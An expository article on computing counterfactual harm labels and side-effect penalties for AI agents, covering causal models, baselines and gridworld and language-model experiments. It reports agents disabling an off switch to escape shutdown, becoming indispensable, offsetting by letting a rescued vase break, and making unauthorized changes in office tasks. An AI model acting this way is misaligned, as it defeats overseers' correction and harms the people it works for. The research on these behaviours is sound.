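# Counterfactual event labels computed by simulating a baseline in a world model

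## What a counterfactual event label is and how it is computed

A counterfactual event label is a mark on the record of an AI agent's behaviour. It shows whether an event, such as damage or injury, happened but would not have happened in an alternative course of events, for instance if the agent had done nothing. The label can be true or false, or a probability. Such labels are useful to designers of AI agents because a rule like "do not cause harm" concerns what the agent's behaviour changed, while a record contains only what happened. One way to estimate what would have happened in the alternative is to simulate it.

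Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The actual run is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. Researchers also call it a trace, path or trajectory.

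### Events that a run can show

Rules are about events, but a state may be only a list of coordinates. An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the vase is broken". A labelling function lists the propositions that hold at each step of a run. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an office on a grid, where the agent can fetch coffee and mail and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its labelling function takes a single transition (old state, action, new state) and returns the events in it. It is easy to tell when a decoration has just broken, because the agent is standing on its square.

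A reward machine uses states and transitions between them to assign reward based on the events so far. The machine for the coffee errand starts in one state and moves to a second when the agent picks up coffee. In the second state, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the office. If a decoration breaks at any point, the machine moves to a final state that gives no reward.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses similar requirements as formulas. Its operator G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step". For example, G(a → F b), from *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), requires that whenever a holds, b holds then or later. "Never break a decoration" is G ¬broken. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that LTL can express requirements on infinite runs that a reward machine cannot.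 This difference hardly matters for a prohibition, because any breach happens within finitely many steps and a finite machine can detect it.

Requirements of this sort are trace properties, which Clarkson and Schneider define as sets of runs. A run complies if it belongs to the set, so we can check compliance by looking at that run alone.

### The vase and the earthquake

Suppose a household robot's record lists, for each of ten steps, where the robot is, what it does and whether a vase is whole. At step 3 the robot bumps into a shelf, and the vase falls and breaks. Consider two worlds in which this happens, one with no earthquake and one with an earthquake at step 5 that would have knocked the vase to the floor if it were still on the shelf. The record is the same in both worlds, because the vase is already broken by step 5 and the record doesn't include tremors.

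The robot determined whether the vase was whole or broken at step 10 in the quiet world, but not in the other. A rule that reads only the run gives the same answer in both worlds, because the run is the same, so it is wrong in one of them. Using a longer formula or a bigger reward machine doesn't change this. Adding a seismograph reading to the record would distinguish these two worlds, but not a pair in which the same tremor shakes a loose shelf in one world and a bolted shelf in the other. Getting the label right requires a model of the world that captures how shelves and vases behave in tremors.

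A rule that uses only the actual run can still be right most of the time. If earthquakes are rare, a vase that the robot knocked over would probably have stayed whole otherwise. The rule works poorly in settings such as medicine or road traffic, where things often go wrong without the agent's involvement.

People's causal judgments also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes an experiment with two clips of animated billiard balls. In both clips, ball A struck ball B in exactly the same way, and B missed a gate. Without the collision, B would have gone through the gate in the first clip, but an obstacle would have stopped it in the second. Participants judged that A had prevented B from going through only in the first clip.

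One objection to calling this "causing" is that the robot broke the vase even in the earthquake world. Gerstenberg distinguishes whether-causes, without which the outcome would not have occurred, from how-causes, which shaped the way it occurred, and finds that people give weight to both. In a chain of collisions, people held a middle ball partly responsible even though they thought the last ball would have gone in without it. The labels treated here capture whether-causation. Holding the robot responsible for the breakage in both worlds requires a different label, and in this example a label computed from the run alone would be enough.

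### The label as an ordinary proposition

Once someone has determined by other means at which steps the agent's conduct made the difference, they can add a proposition, "harm", to the run and mark it true at those steps. "Never cause harm" then becomes G ¬harm, which has the same form as the rule about decorations. In the coffee machine, "harm" replaces "decoration broken" on the arrow to the final state. All the existing methods for checking runs and training agents work unchanged.

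The difficult part is now computing the label. The labelling function of Toro Icarte and colleagues needs only one transition. A function that marks "harm" also needs a model of the environment and a decision about what the agent should have been doing instead. It must also compare outcomes over a number of later steps, called the horizon, which the designer has to fix in advance. The robot's bump at step 3 is harmful if the comparison ends at step 4 but harmless if it runs to step 10, because the earthquake comes in between.

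### Replaying the run with one thing changed

The alternative course of events is called the baseline. Producing it requires a world model, which here means any model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers may train the model on data or write it by hand, and a hand-written one is often called a simulator. The term is used more loosely elsewhere, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

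The aim is to replay this particular day with the same chance events and change only what the agent did, so a world model that gives only probabilities for the next state is not quite enough. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who chose between two job offers and wonders how the other job would have gone. Statistics on how people fare at the other company do not answer her question, because she wants to hold fixed all the unrecorded facts about the two companies and vary only her choice.

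A structural causal model makes this possible. It separates chance from mechanism by writing each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and a hidden disturbance, which stands for every chance factor that influenced the run and went unrecorded. For an MDP, Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, write

S′ = f(S, A, U)

where S is the state, A the action, U the hidden disturbance and S′ the next state. Given U, nothing is left to chance, and one can feed the same U into f together with a different action. Computing a label then takes five steps.

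1. **Infer the hidden disturbance from the actual run.** A simple method is to draw values of U at random and discard every draw for which f does not return the next state that really followed. The surviving draws are the kinds of luck compatible with the record.
2. **Replace the agent's action by the default.** The default is whatever the agent is supposed to do in the baseline: nothing at all, or braking, or withholding a treatment. The choice matters a great deal.
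3. **Roll the model forward** from that point to the horizon, using the disturbance from the first step. The resulting sequence of states is a rollout. If it extends past the end of the record, there is nothing left to infer from, and Kazemi and Paoletti draw fresh disturbances for the remaining steps.
4. **Test the rollout for the event**, with the same labelling function that reads the actual run.
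5. **Compare** the two results.

The causal-inference literature calls the first three steps abduction, action and prediction. If the default action is the one the agent took, the replay must reproduce the actual run, so any difference between the two means the program has a bug.

How precisely the first step can infer the hidden disturbance depends on the record. Buesing and colleagues tested their method on a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on a 10 × 10 grid where each tile has a 0.9 probability of being blanked out in each observation. The hidden disturbance is the puzzle's starting layout. A long run determines the layout almost completely, but a short one can leave it highly uncertain. Inferring disturbances from a real run also reduces reliance on the model's distribution of chance factors, which may be poor even when its mechanisms are good. Buesing and colleagues therefore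 expect replays of real runs to be more accurate than simulations from scratch when the mechanisms are right and the distribution of chance factors is hard to model.

### The definition, and a worked example

Let E(run) equal 1 if the event occurs in a run within the horizon, and 0 otherwise. The label is true when the event occurs in the actual run and not in the baseline:

label = E(actual run) × (1 − E(baseline))

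Usually several disturbances are compatible with the record, and each gives its own baseline, so the label becomes a probability. It is the share of simulated baselines without the event if the event occurred in the actual run, and 0 otherwise. This share estimates what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity, which is the probability that one event would not have occurred without another, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists want the same quantity when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular patient's disease.

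Suppose the vase is in a town where the chance of an earthquake strong enough to topple it is 30 percent on any given day. The record doesn't show whether there was a tremor, so the actual run fits a day with such an earthquake as well as a day without one, and the first step leaves the chance at 30 percent. If the vase breaks in 30 of 100 baselines in which the robot stands still and survives in the other 70, the label has probability 0.7. Now suppose the record also includes a seismograph reading of a tremor that the model treats as strong enough. Every draw consistent with the record then contains that tremor, the vase breaks in all 100 baselines, and the label drops to 0. The earlier 0.7 therefore reflected uncertainty about whether there was an earthquake that day, not how harmful the robot's action was.

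A rule such as G ¬harm requires harm to be either true or false, so we have to choose a probability threshold. The vase counts as harm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Courts also use a threshold, since the civil standard of "more probable than not" amounts to 0.5. As Tian and Pearl note, courts have often looked for a relative risk above 2, meaning that the exposure more than doubles the probability of the outcome. If nothing else influences both exposure and outcome, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above 0.5.

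Thresholds cause two problems. The first is that sampling error can change the label. If the true value is 0.7, a batch of 100 rollouts will reach a threshold of 0.75 about one time in six, so the same run can get different labels when the batch is repeated. Using more rollouts reduces this error but takes more computation. The second problem remains however many rollouts are used. Ten runs with a label of 0.49 each all fall below a threshold of 0.5, although the agent probably changed the outcome in about five of them. An agent that learns from the thresholded label has no reason to avoid such runs. Keeping the probability and penalizing the agent in proportion to it avoids this, but then the rule is no longer a plain prohibition.

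Gerstenberg's account of human judgment uses nearly the same arithmetic. The model removes ball A from the scene, simulates ball B's path several times with random perturbations, and counts how often B misses the gate. If B misses in three of four simulations, the model assigns a 75 percent probability that A caused B to go through. Across 18 animations, participants' causal judgments had a correlation of 0.96 with other participants' counterfactual judgments.

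### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

It is easy to answer the wrong question with a simulation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) separates three kinds of question, which it calls seeing, doing and imagining.

| Kind of question | Notation | For the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (seeing) | P(y \| x) | How often do vases break on days when the robot stands still? |
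| Intervention (doing) | P(y \| do(x)) | If the robot is made to stand still, will the vase break? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | The robot bumped the shelf and the vase broke. Would it have broken if the robot had stood still? |

Prediction goes wrong when something influences both the robot and the vase. If the robot's owners switch it off whenever they expect an earthquake, vases will break more often on days when it stands still, and standing still will look dangerous. An intervention removes that problem by setting the action from outside, but it still concerns days in general, while the label is about one particular day.

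The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the first step of the procedure is carried out. Skipping that step and simulating with fresh disturbances gives 0.7 for the vase whether or not the seismograph registered a tremor. Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, the average of the counterfactual answers over all the runs it can produce equals the interventional answer. Skipping the step therefore gives the right overall rate of breakage in the baseline but mislabels individual runs, which the label is meant to describe.

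### Counterfactuals inside the logic

One can extend the logic so that the formula itself refers to the alternative, instead of computing the label separately and adding it to the run. Kazemi and Paoletti do this in PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic). Its main operator states that a temporal formula would have held with at least (or at most) a given probability if a change, such as a switch of policy, had taken effect a given number of steps ago. In this logic, the vase label with a threshold of 0.7 means that the vase is broken and that, if the robot had switched to standing still at step 3, the vase would have stayed whole up to the horizon with probability at least 0.7. If the number of steps is zero, the operator expresses an intervention from the present onwards.

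To evaluate such a formula, Kazemi and Paoletti sample disturbances and count the outcomes, much as in the five steps above. In one test, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid had ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. At each step, there was a small probability that it would make a different move from the one its policy chose. They recorded runs under a deliberately careless policy and asked how a better policy would have done with the same disturbances. The better policy did clearly better, though its advantage was smaller when it took over one step later. Their procedure does not handle counterfactuals nested inside counterfactuals, for which the number of samples would grow exponentially.

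Like the separate label, PCFTL needs a structural causal model, and Kazemi and Paoletti assume one particular form of it. This assumption matters because many structural models fit the same MDP but give different counterfactuals, as Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) stress in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*.

*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals and doesn't use a causal model. For Lewis, "if A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true, roughly, when B holds in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. "Might" requires only that B hold in some of them. Finkbeiner and Siber treat runs as the worlds, so a formula can express "if the elevator had moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor".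 They show that a computer can always decide whether a given run satisfies such a formula.

In place of the causal model, they need a similarity relation, which determines which of two runs is closer to the actual one. If only changes to the robot's actions count, runs with and without the earthquake are equally close, so the vase might have survived, but it is false that it would have. If the earthquake is also held fixed, there is a definite answer for each world. The later paper *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes the relation as the agent's internal causal model. The user of the logic still has to decide what stays the same when the action changes.

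### A different use of the word

In the reward-machine literature, "counterfactual experiences" are real steps whose rewards are recomputed as if the reward machine had been in another state. Suppose that an agent walks into the office without having fetched the coffee. The machine is in its first state and gives no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues also compute the reward the machine would have given for the same step in its second state, with the coffee already in hand, and train the agent on both versions. The agent therefore learns the route to the office before it has ever found the coffee. The physical step is identical in the two versions; only the machine's state differs, and the designer knows the machine's rules exactly. Unlike a counterfactual event label, this technique does not involve simulating another course of events, so it does not help to decide whether the robot made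 the difference to the vase. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual updates" for the same relabelling.

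## Choosing the baseline for side-effect penalties in gridworlds

In the household robot example, the alternative to bumping the shelf was standing still. Choosing a different alternative, or baseline, can reverse the label. The most systematic comparison of baselines comes from research on side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. Researchers used gridworlds, small simulated floors on which an agent moves one square at a time. These worlds are mostly deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. In a deterministic world there is no hidden disturbance to infer, so if two labels for the same run differ, the baseline is the reason.

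A side-effect penalty spares the designer from listing everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract one from the task reward at every step, so that the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent has reached, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable β, an agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it walks around a vase to cross a room.

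### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀. It requires no simulation, but it penalizes the agent for every change since the start, including changes that people or natural processes made.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues compute it by running a policy that always chooses the no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) present an earlier version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, comparing the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a probability, they imagine that the start signal travels through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. A world where the AI was never switched on differs slightly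 from one where it is always idle, since people may react to the mere presence of a machine. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that engineers whose machine failed to start would probably try again.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing in the latest one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it so that the agent is penalized only once for each action and not at all for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it when they revised their paper in 2019.

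### Measuring the difference

One way to measure the difference is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking more does not increase the penalty.

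Relative reachability avoids this by taking all states into account:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder x is to reach from the actual state s than from the baseline s′, and the max drops states that have become easier to reach. Suppose a world consists of two vases, each whole or broken, giving four states. With both vases whole and no discounting, all four are reachable. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

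Attainable utility replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Vᵣ(s) is the most reward of kind r that an agent could collect from s onwards. An agent that wrecks a machine loses the ability to earn any reward that depends on the machine, so the penalty rises even if nobody thought to forbid wrecking it. Turner and colleagues write their version in terms of actions:

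R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s for an agent that then pursues auxiliary reward i, and ∅ is the no-op. Dividing by the total value under the no-op makes the penalty independent of the units of reward and gives λ, which plays the role of β, a definite scale. An action that ends the episode reduces every Qᵢ to zero, so the fraction equals 1. If the goal is worth 1 and reaching it ends the episode, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random for each trial and found that five were enough to prevent side effects.

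A counterfactual event label has the same form as a very simple side-effect penalty. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. If only losses count, the penalty is max(V(s′) − V(s), 0), where s′ is the baseline state and s is the actual state. This equals 1 exactly when the vase is whole in the baseline and broken in the actual run, which is the definition of the label. The experiments on penalties are therefore also evidence about which baselines suit labels.

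### Rolling both states forward

The stepwise baseline on its own misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, as it would have been without the drop. By the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline starts from a state in which it is already falling, so it breaks in the baseline too.

The remedy is to run the model forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the two futures. These are inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, and so miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues use all later steps, replacing each value Vₓ(s) in the measure with

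RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k steps of inaction from s. Nothing falls outside this sum, although very late effects carry little weight.

Rollouts can change a penalty greatly. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step loses only 1 of this, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty without rollouts is 1. In a rollout where the agent keeps doing nothing, it is shut down, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 that they used in their experiments.

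### One vase under each baseline

Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break at step 3 if nobody touches it. The agent takes it off the belt at step 1 and puts it back at step 2, three squares from the end. The vase breaks at step 5. Whether the agent counts as having broken the vase depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | The vase in the baseline | "Broke the vase" |
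|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole | True |
| Inaction from the start | Breaks at step 3 | False |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Whole at step 2, like the real one; broken at step 5, like the real one | False at every step |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts of three steps or more | Stays whole beside the belt | True at step 2 |

The starting-state label is true for a bad reason, since it would also be true of an agent that never moved. The inaction label is false because the vase ended up no worse off than it would have without the agent. With rollouts, the stepwise label marks the action that put a safe vase in danger. The last two labels are both correct, but the inaction label covers the whole run and the stepwise label covers a single action. If the vase was worth rescuing, a designer will want step 2 to be marked.

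### The Sushi, Vase and Box experiments

Krakovna and colleagues built gridworlds in which a poor penalty leads to visibly bad behaviour. They used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of no-ops, so errors in simulating the baseline did not affect the results.

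Each penalty was tested with eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, and the value kept was the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer actually wanted. Designers outside the laboratory have no such score for tuning β, so the successes are best cases. The failures are more informative because they occurred even with the best of the eight values.

In the Sushi world, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties knocked the dish off, because eating the sushi removes options that were available in that state. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, so the penalty caused this interference.

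*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defined interference. Under its definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy scores higher from the starting state than the baseline policy does when the task reward is set to zero and only the side-effect term remains.

The Vase world has the same belt as the example above, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off it. With the inaction baseline, most agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It happens because the vase soon breaks in the baseline. While the real vase is safe on the floor, the agent would need several steps to reach a state where it is broken, so discounted reachability gives a small penalty at every step until the agent lets the vase break.

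In the Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route traps the box permanently in a corner, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. An agent with no penalty took the short route, as did every agent with the unreachability penalty, which is at its maximum for either push.

The table shows the outcomes for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
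|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interferes | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | Passes | Offsets, with exceptions | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The exceptions show that offsetting depends on the measure as well as the baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses passed the Vase world with the inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so under this measure there is no penalty to offset. Attainable utility that counted only losses led to offsetting in only some runs, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to training that had not converged. A label for "the vase broke" also counts only losses, so it gives an agent no reason to put the vase back on the belt, but with the inaction baseline it also gives no reason to leave the vase off.

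Turner and colleagues found much the same in five gridworlds, using agents that plan ahead with a perfect model. The attainable utility penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts had the best outcome in all five. The agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person when they changed the baseline to the starting state, and put a rescued vase back on the belt when they changed it to inaction.

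In another test, an agent penalized only for losses of attainable utility disabled its off switch. Escaping shutdown increases what an agent can achieve, so it incurs no penalty. Event labels also miss this behavior, but the fix is easy. Disabling a switch is visible in the record, so a designer can forbid it with an ordinary proposition that needs no baseline.

### The open door

Stepwise inaction passed these tests, but that did not settle the choice in its favour, because it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout at the moment of opening predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalised then. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no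 further penalty and closing it does not cancel the earlier one. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would have stayed at home and the vase would be intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one that people want.

For this reason they recommend going back to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. They prove that their version of the penalty, used with this baseline, never creates an incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. The designer can prevent unwanted offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, for example at every step when the vase is off the belt.

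In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that earns reward while it runs has a reason to resist shutdown. Lindner et al. suggest using a causal graph to tell which later states are consequences of the goal, and letting the agent undo only the others. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state. A cruder remedy is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, which works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress.

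A label computed after the run can avoid part of the problem, because the labeller knows what happened after the agent opened the door. A penalty during training has to rely on a prediction, and the inaction rollout simulates an agent that opens the door and then freezes. If the agent in the finished run closed the door, the vase is whole and the label is false. The vase is broken if the agent left the door open, and comparing the run with a baseline in which the agent stayed at home makes the label true. The label still applies to opening the door rather than walking away, because the vase also breaks in the baseline that starts at that later step.

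### When doing nothing means a crash

Inaction is a reasonable default for a robot in a living room, but not for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent spills coffee in the car while driving. The coffee would also have spilled in the crash, so the agent gets no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The labels "spilled the coffee", "scratched the door" and "bruised the passenger" are all false, because each event also happens in the baseline. Rollouts make this worse because they continue the baseline until the car has left the road.

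Measures that count gains as well as losses have the opposite fault on the same road. Every turn of the wheel averts a predicted crash, which is a large change, so the agent is penalized at every bend for driving properly. It would do better to install a device that steers for it and be penalized once. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* treats this kind of behaviour as a general defect of stepwise inaction, under which the agent would give up reward at one time to restrict its own choices later.

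The baseline of inaction from the start handles the coffee correctly if the run begins with the car parked. It fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, because the car is already moving in the starting state. Lindner and colleagues raise this case.

An agent can also make its own inaction harmful by making people depend on it. Suppose a firm hands its payroll to an agent, and within a year the clerks who used to do the work have left. One month, the agent makes a mistake and 10 of the firm's 100 employees go unpaid. If the agent had done nothing that month, nobody would have been paid, so the stepwise label "left an employee unpaid" is false for all ten. In the agent's first month, the same mistake would have made the label true for all ten, because the clerks could still have stepped in. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the clerks never leave, so the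 label is true in both months.

When the agent takes over, a long enough inaction rollout shows the dependence, because the clerks leave, the agent stays idle and the wages go unpaid. The agent is therefore penalized at that point for a failure that may never happen, and afterwards it can do anything short of total failure without further penalty. If this single penalty is smaller than the penalties the agent avoids later, the agent gains by becoming indispensable. Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes this incentive only if the start predates the dependence. If the firm replaces the agent with a new version and restarts the baseline, the clerks are gone from the baseline too.

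### Other defaults and what they cost

A designer can replace inaction with a default that suits the task, such as following the road at a steady speed. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues say experts may be able to write a safe default policy for a given system, but that this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that must be solved before such penalties can be used there. Some fields already have a default, such as a standard treatment in medicine or the terms of a contract in commerce.

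This reflects a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, because it is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact rather than a standard for judging performance.

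Krakovna and colleagues' view better suits a label meant to record causation. If the default is a careful driver, an agent that merely fails to prevent an accident the careful driver would have prevented will be labeled as its cause. That may be the right verdict on a hired driver, but it depends on what the driver owed the passengers, which a simulation can't determine.

Another reply is to change what the agent does after the step in question. In an inaction rollout, an agent that has just jumped cannot prepare for its landing. Lindner and colleagues therefore propose that the agent follow its own current policy in the rollout from the actual state. One could use that policy in the baseline rollout too, so that the baseline skips one action and then continues as usual. On the winding road, the car would drift briefly and recover without spilling the coffee, and the label for a spill would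 be true.

Using rollouts of the agent's policy as the baseline also has drawbacks. The model must predict the results of all the agent's actions, whereas inaction rollouts only require it to predict what happens when the agent does nothing. The policy changes during training, so the penalty for the same action changes with it. If the policy or the environment involves chance, the designer has to average over many rollouts.

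A less obvious drawback is that a persistent agent can escape the label. In the earlier vase example, if the baseline skips the action of putting the vase back on the belt and then follows the agent's own policy, the agent will probably put the vase back one step later. The vase then breaks in the baseline too, so the label is false. The more determined an agent is to do harm, the less difference any single action makes. Inaction rollouts do not have this flaw, so a designer may need to compute both labels and look at the runs where they disagree.

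### Larger environments and language-model agents

Outside gridworlds, small differences can grow into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If we compare that day with how it would otherwise have gone, the AI is responsible for the result. Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's impact should still count as low, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

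Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic environments, where every action changes the future in many ways, a strong side-effect penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a weak one allows real damage. They take up Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions. This avoids blaming the agent for outcomes whose probability it didn't change. But the comparison is interventional, so it measures how the actions change the probability of an outcome, not whether a particular outcome would have happened without them, which is the counterfactual question.

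The first large test took place in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with a single auxiliary reward, which a small neural network had learned from random exploration. They used a stepwise inaction baseline for training, comparing each action with a no-op one step ahead, without rollouts. To score side effects, they switched to a baseline of inaction from the start and compared the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

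In the three tasks where nothing appeared at random, these agents caused about 28, 63 and 75 percent of the side effects that an agent with no penalty caused. In the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing at random, they caused 39 percent and earned 11 percent more reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tested a penalty based on the distance from the starting state. It reduced side effects well in the three static tasks, but in the fourth the agent wandered and usually earned no reward at all. The starting-state baseline's weakness in a changing world thus appeared at scale, although the agent failed by getting nothing done rather than by interfering.

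Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes attainable-utility impact one of five parts of the utility function for an agent designed to accept correction, and leaves open how to estimate that part accurately.

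For language-model agents, which act by writing text and calling software tools, it is often unclear what would count as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to text adventure games in which the player must choose one of about five actions. These games have no no-op, so the baseline is whichever action involves the fewest ethical violations. Five smaller language models, each checking for one kind of problem such as dishonesty or harm, score every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the five models' scores for it and their scores for the baseline.

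Overman and Bayati also address how to tune β. Their weight λ changes after every step by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ measures the avoidable violations just committed, α is the rate the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. In ten runs of one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 percent. With α set to 15 percent, the rate was 12.7 percent and the reward was about the same. An agent that always took the baseline action committed no violations but earned roughly a third less.

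This method keeps the form of the gridworld penalty but does not simulate the game forward, so a delayed effect counts only if one of the scoring models predicts it. The baseline also now represents the best available conduct rather than what would happen anyway. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action is always harmless and acknowledge that specifying such an action is difficult in some domains.

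*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalizes harm more directly. Its language-model agents do each other favours that can damage an absent team's work. The penalty cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Setting β too high has the same effect in a gridworld.

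*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluation rather than training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses no baseline. It presents 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of changes the user has authorized, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. Across 11 models, 15.2 percent of all runs included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

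A list can replace the baseline in these tasks because only the agent changes anything in the simulated office. The starting state and the inaction baseline are therefore identical, as in the Box world. The list shows whether a change was permitted, but not whether it hurt anyone. In a real office, colleagues edit the same calendar and answer the same customers while the agent works, so determining which changes the agent caused requires a baseline again.

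## Counting only the harm a medical treatment caused

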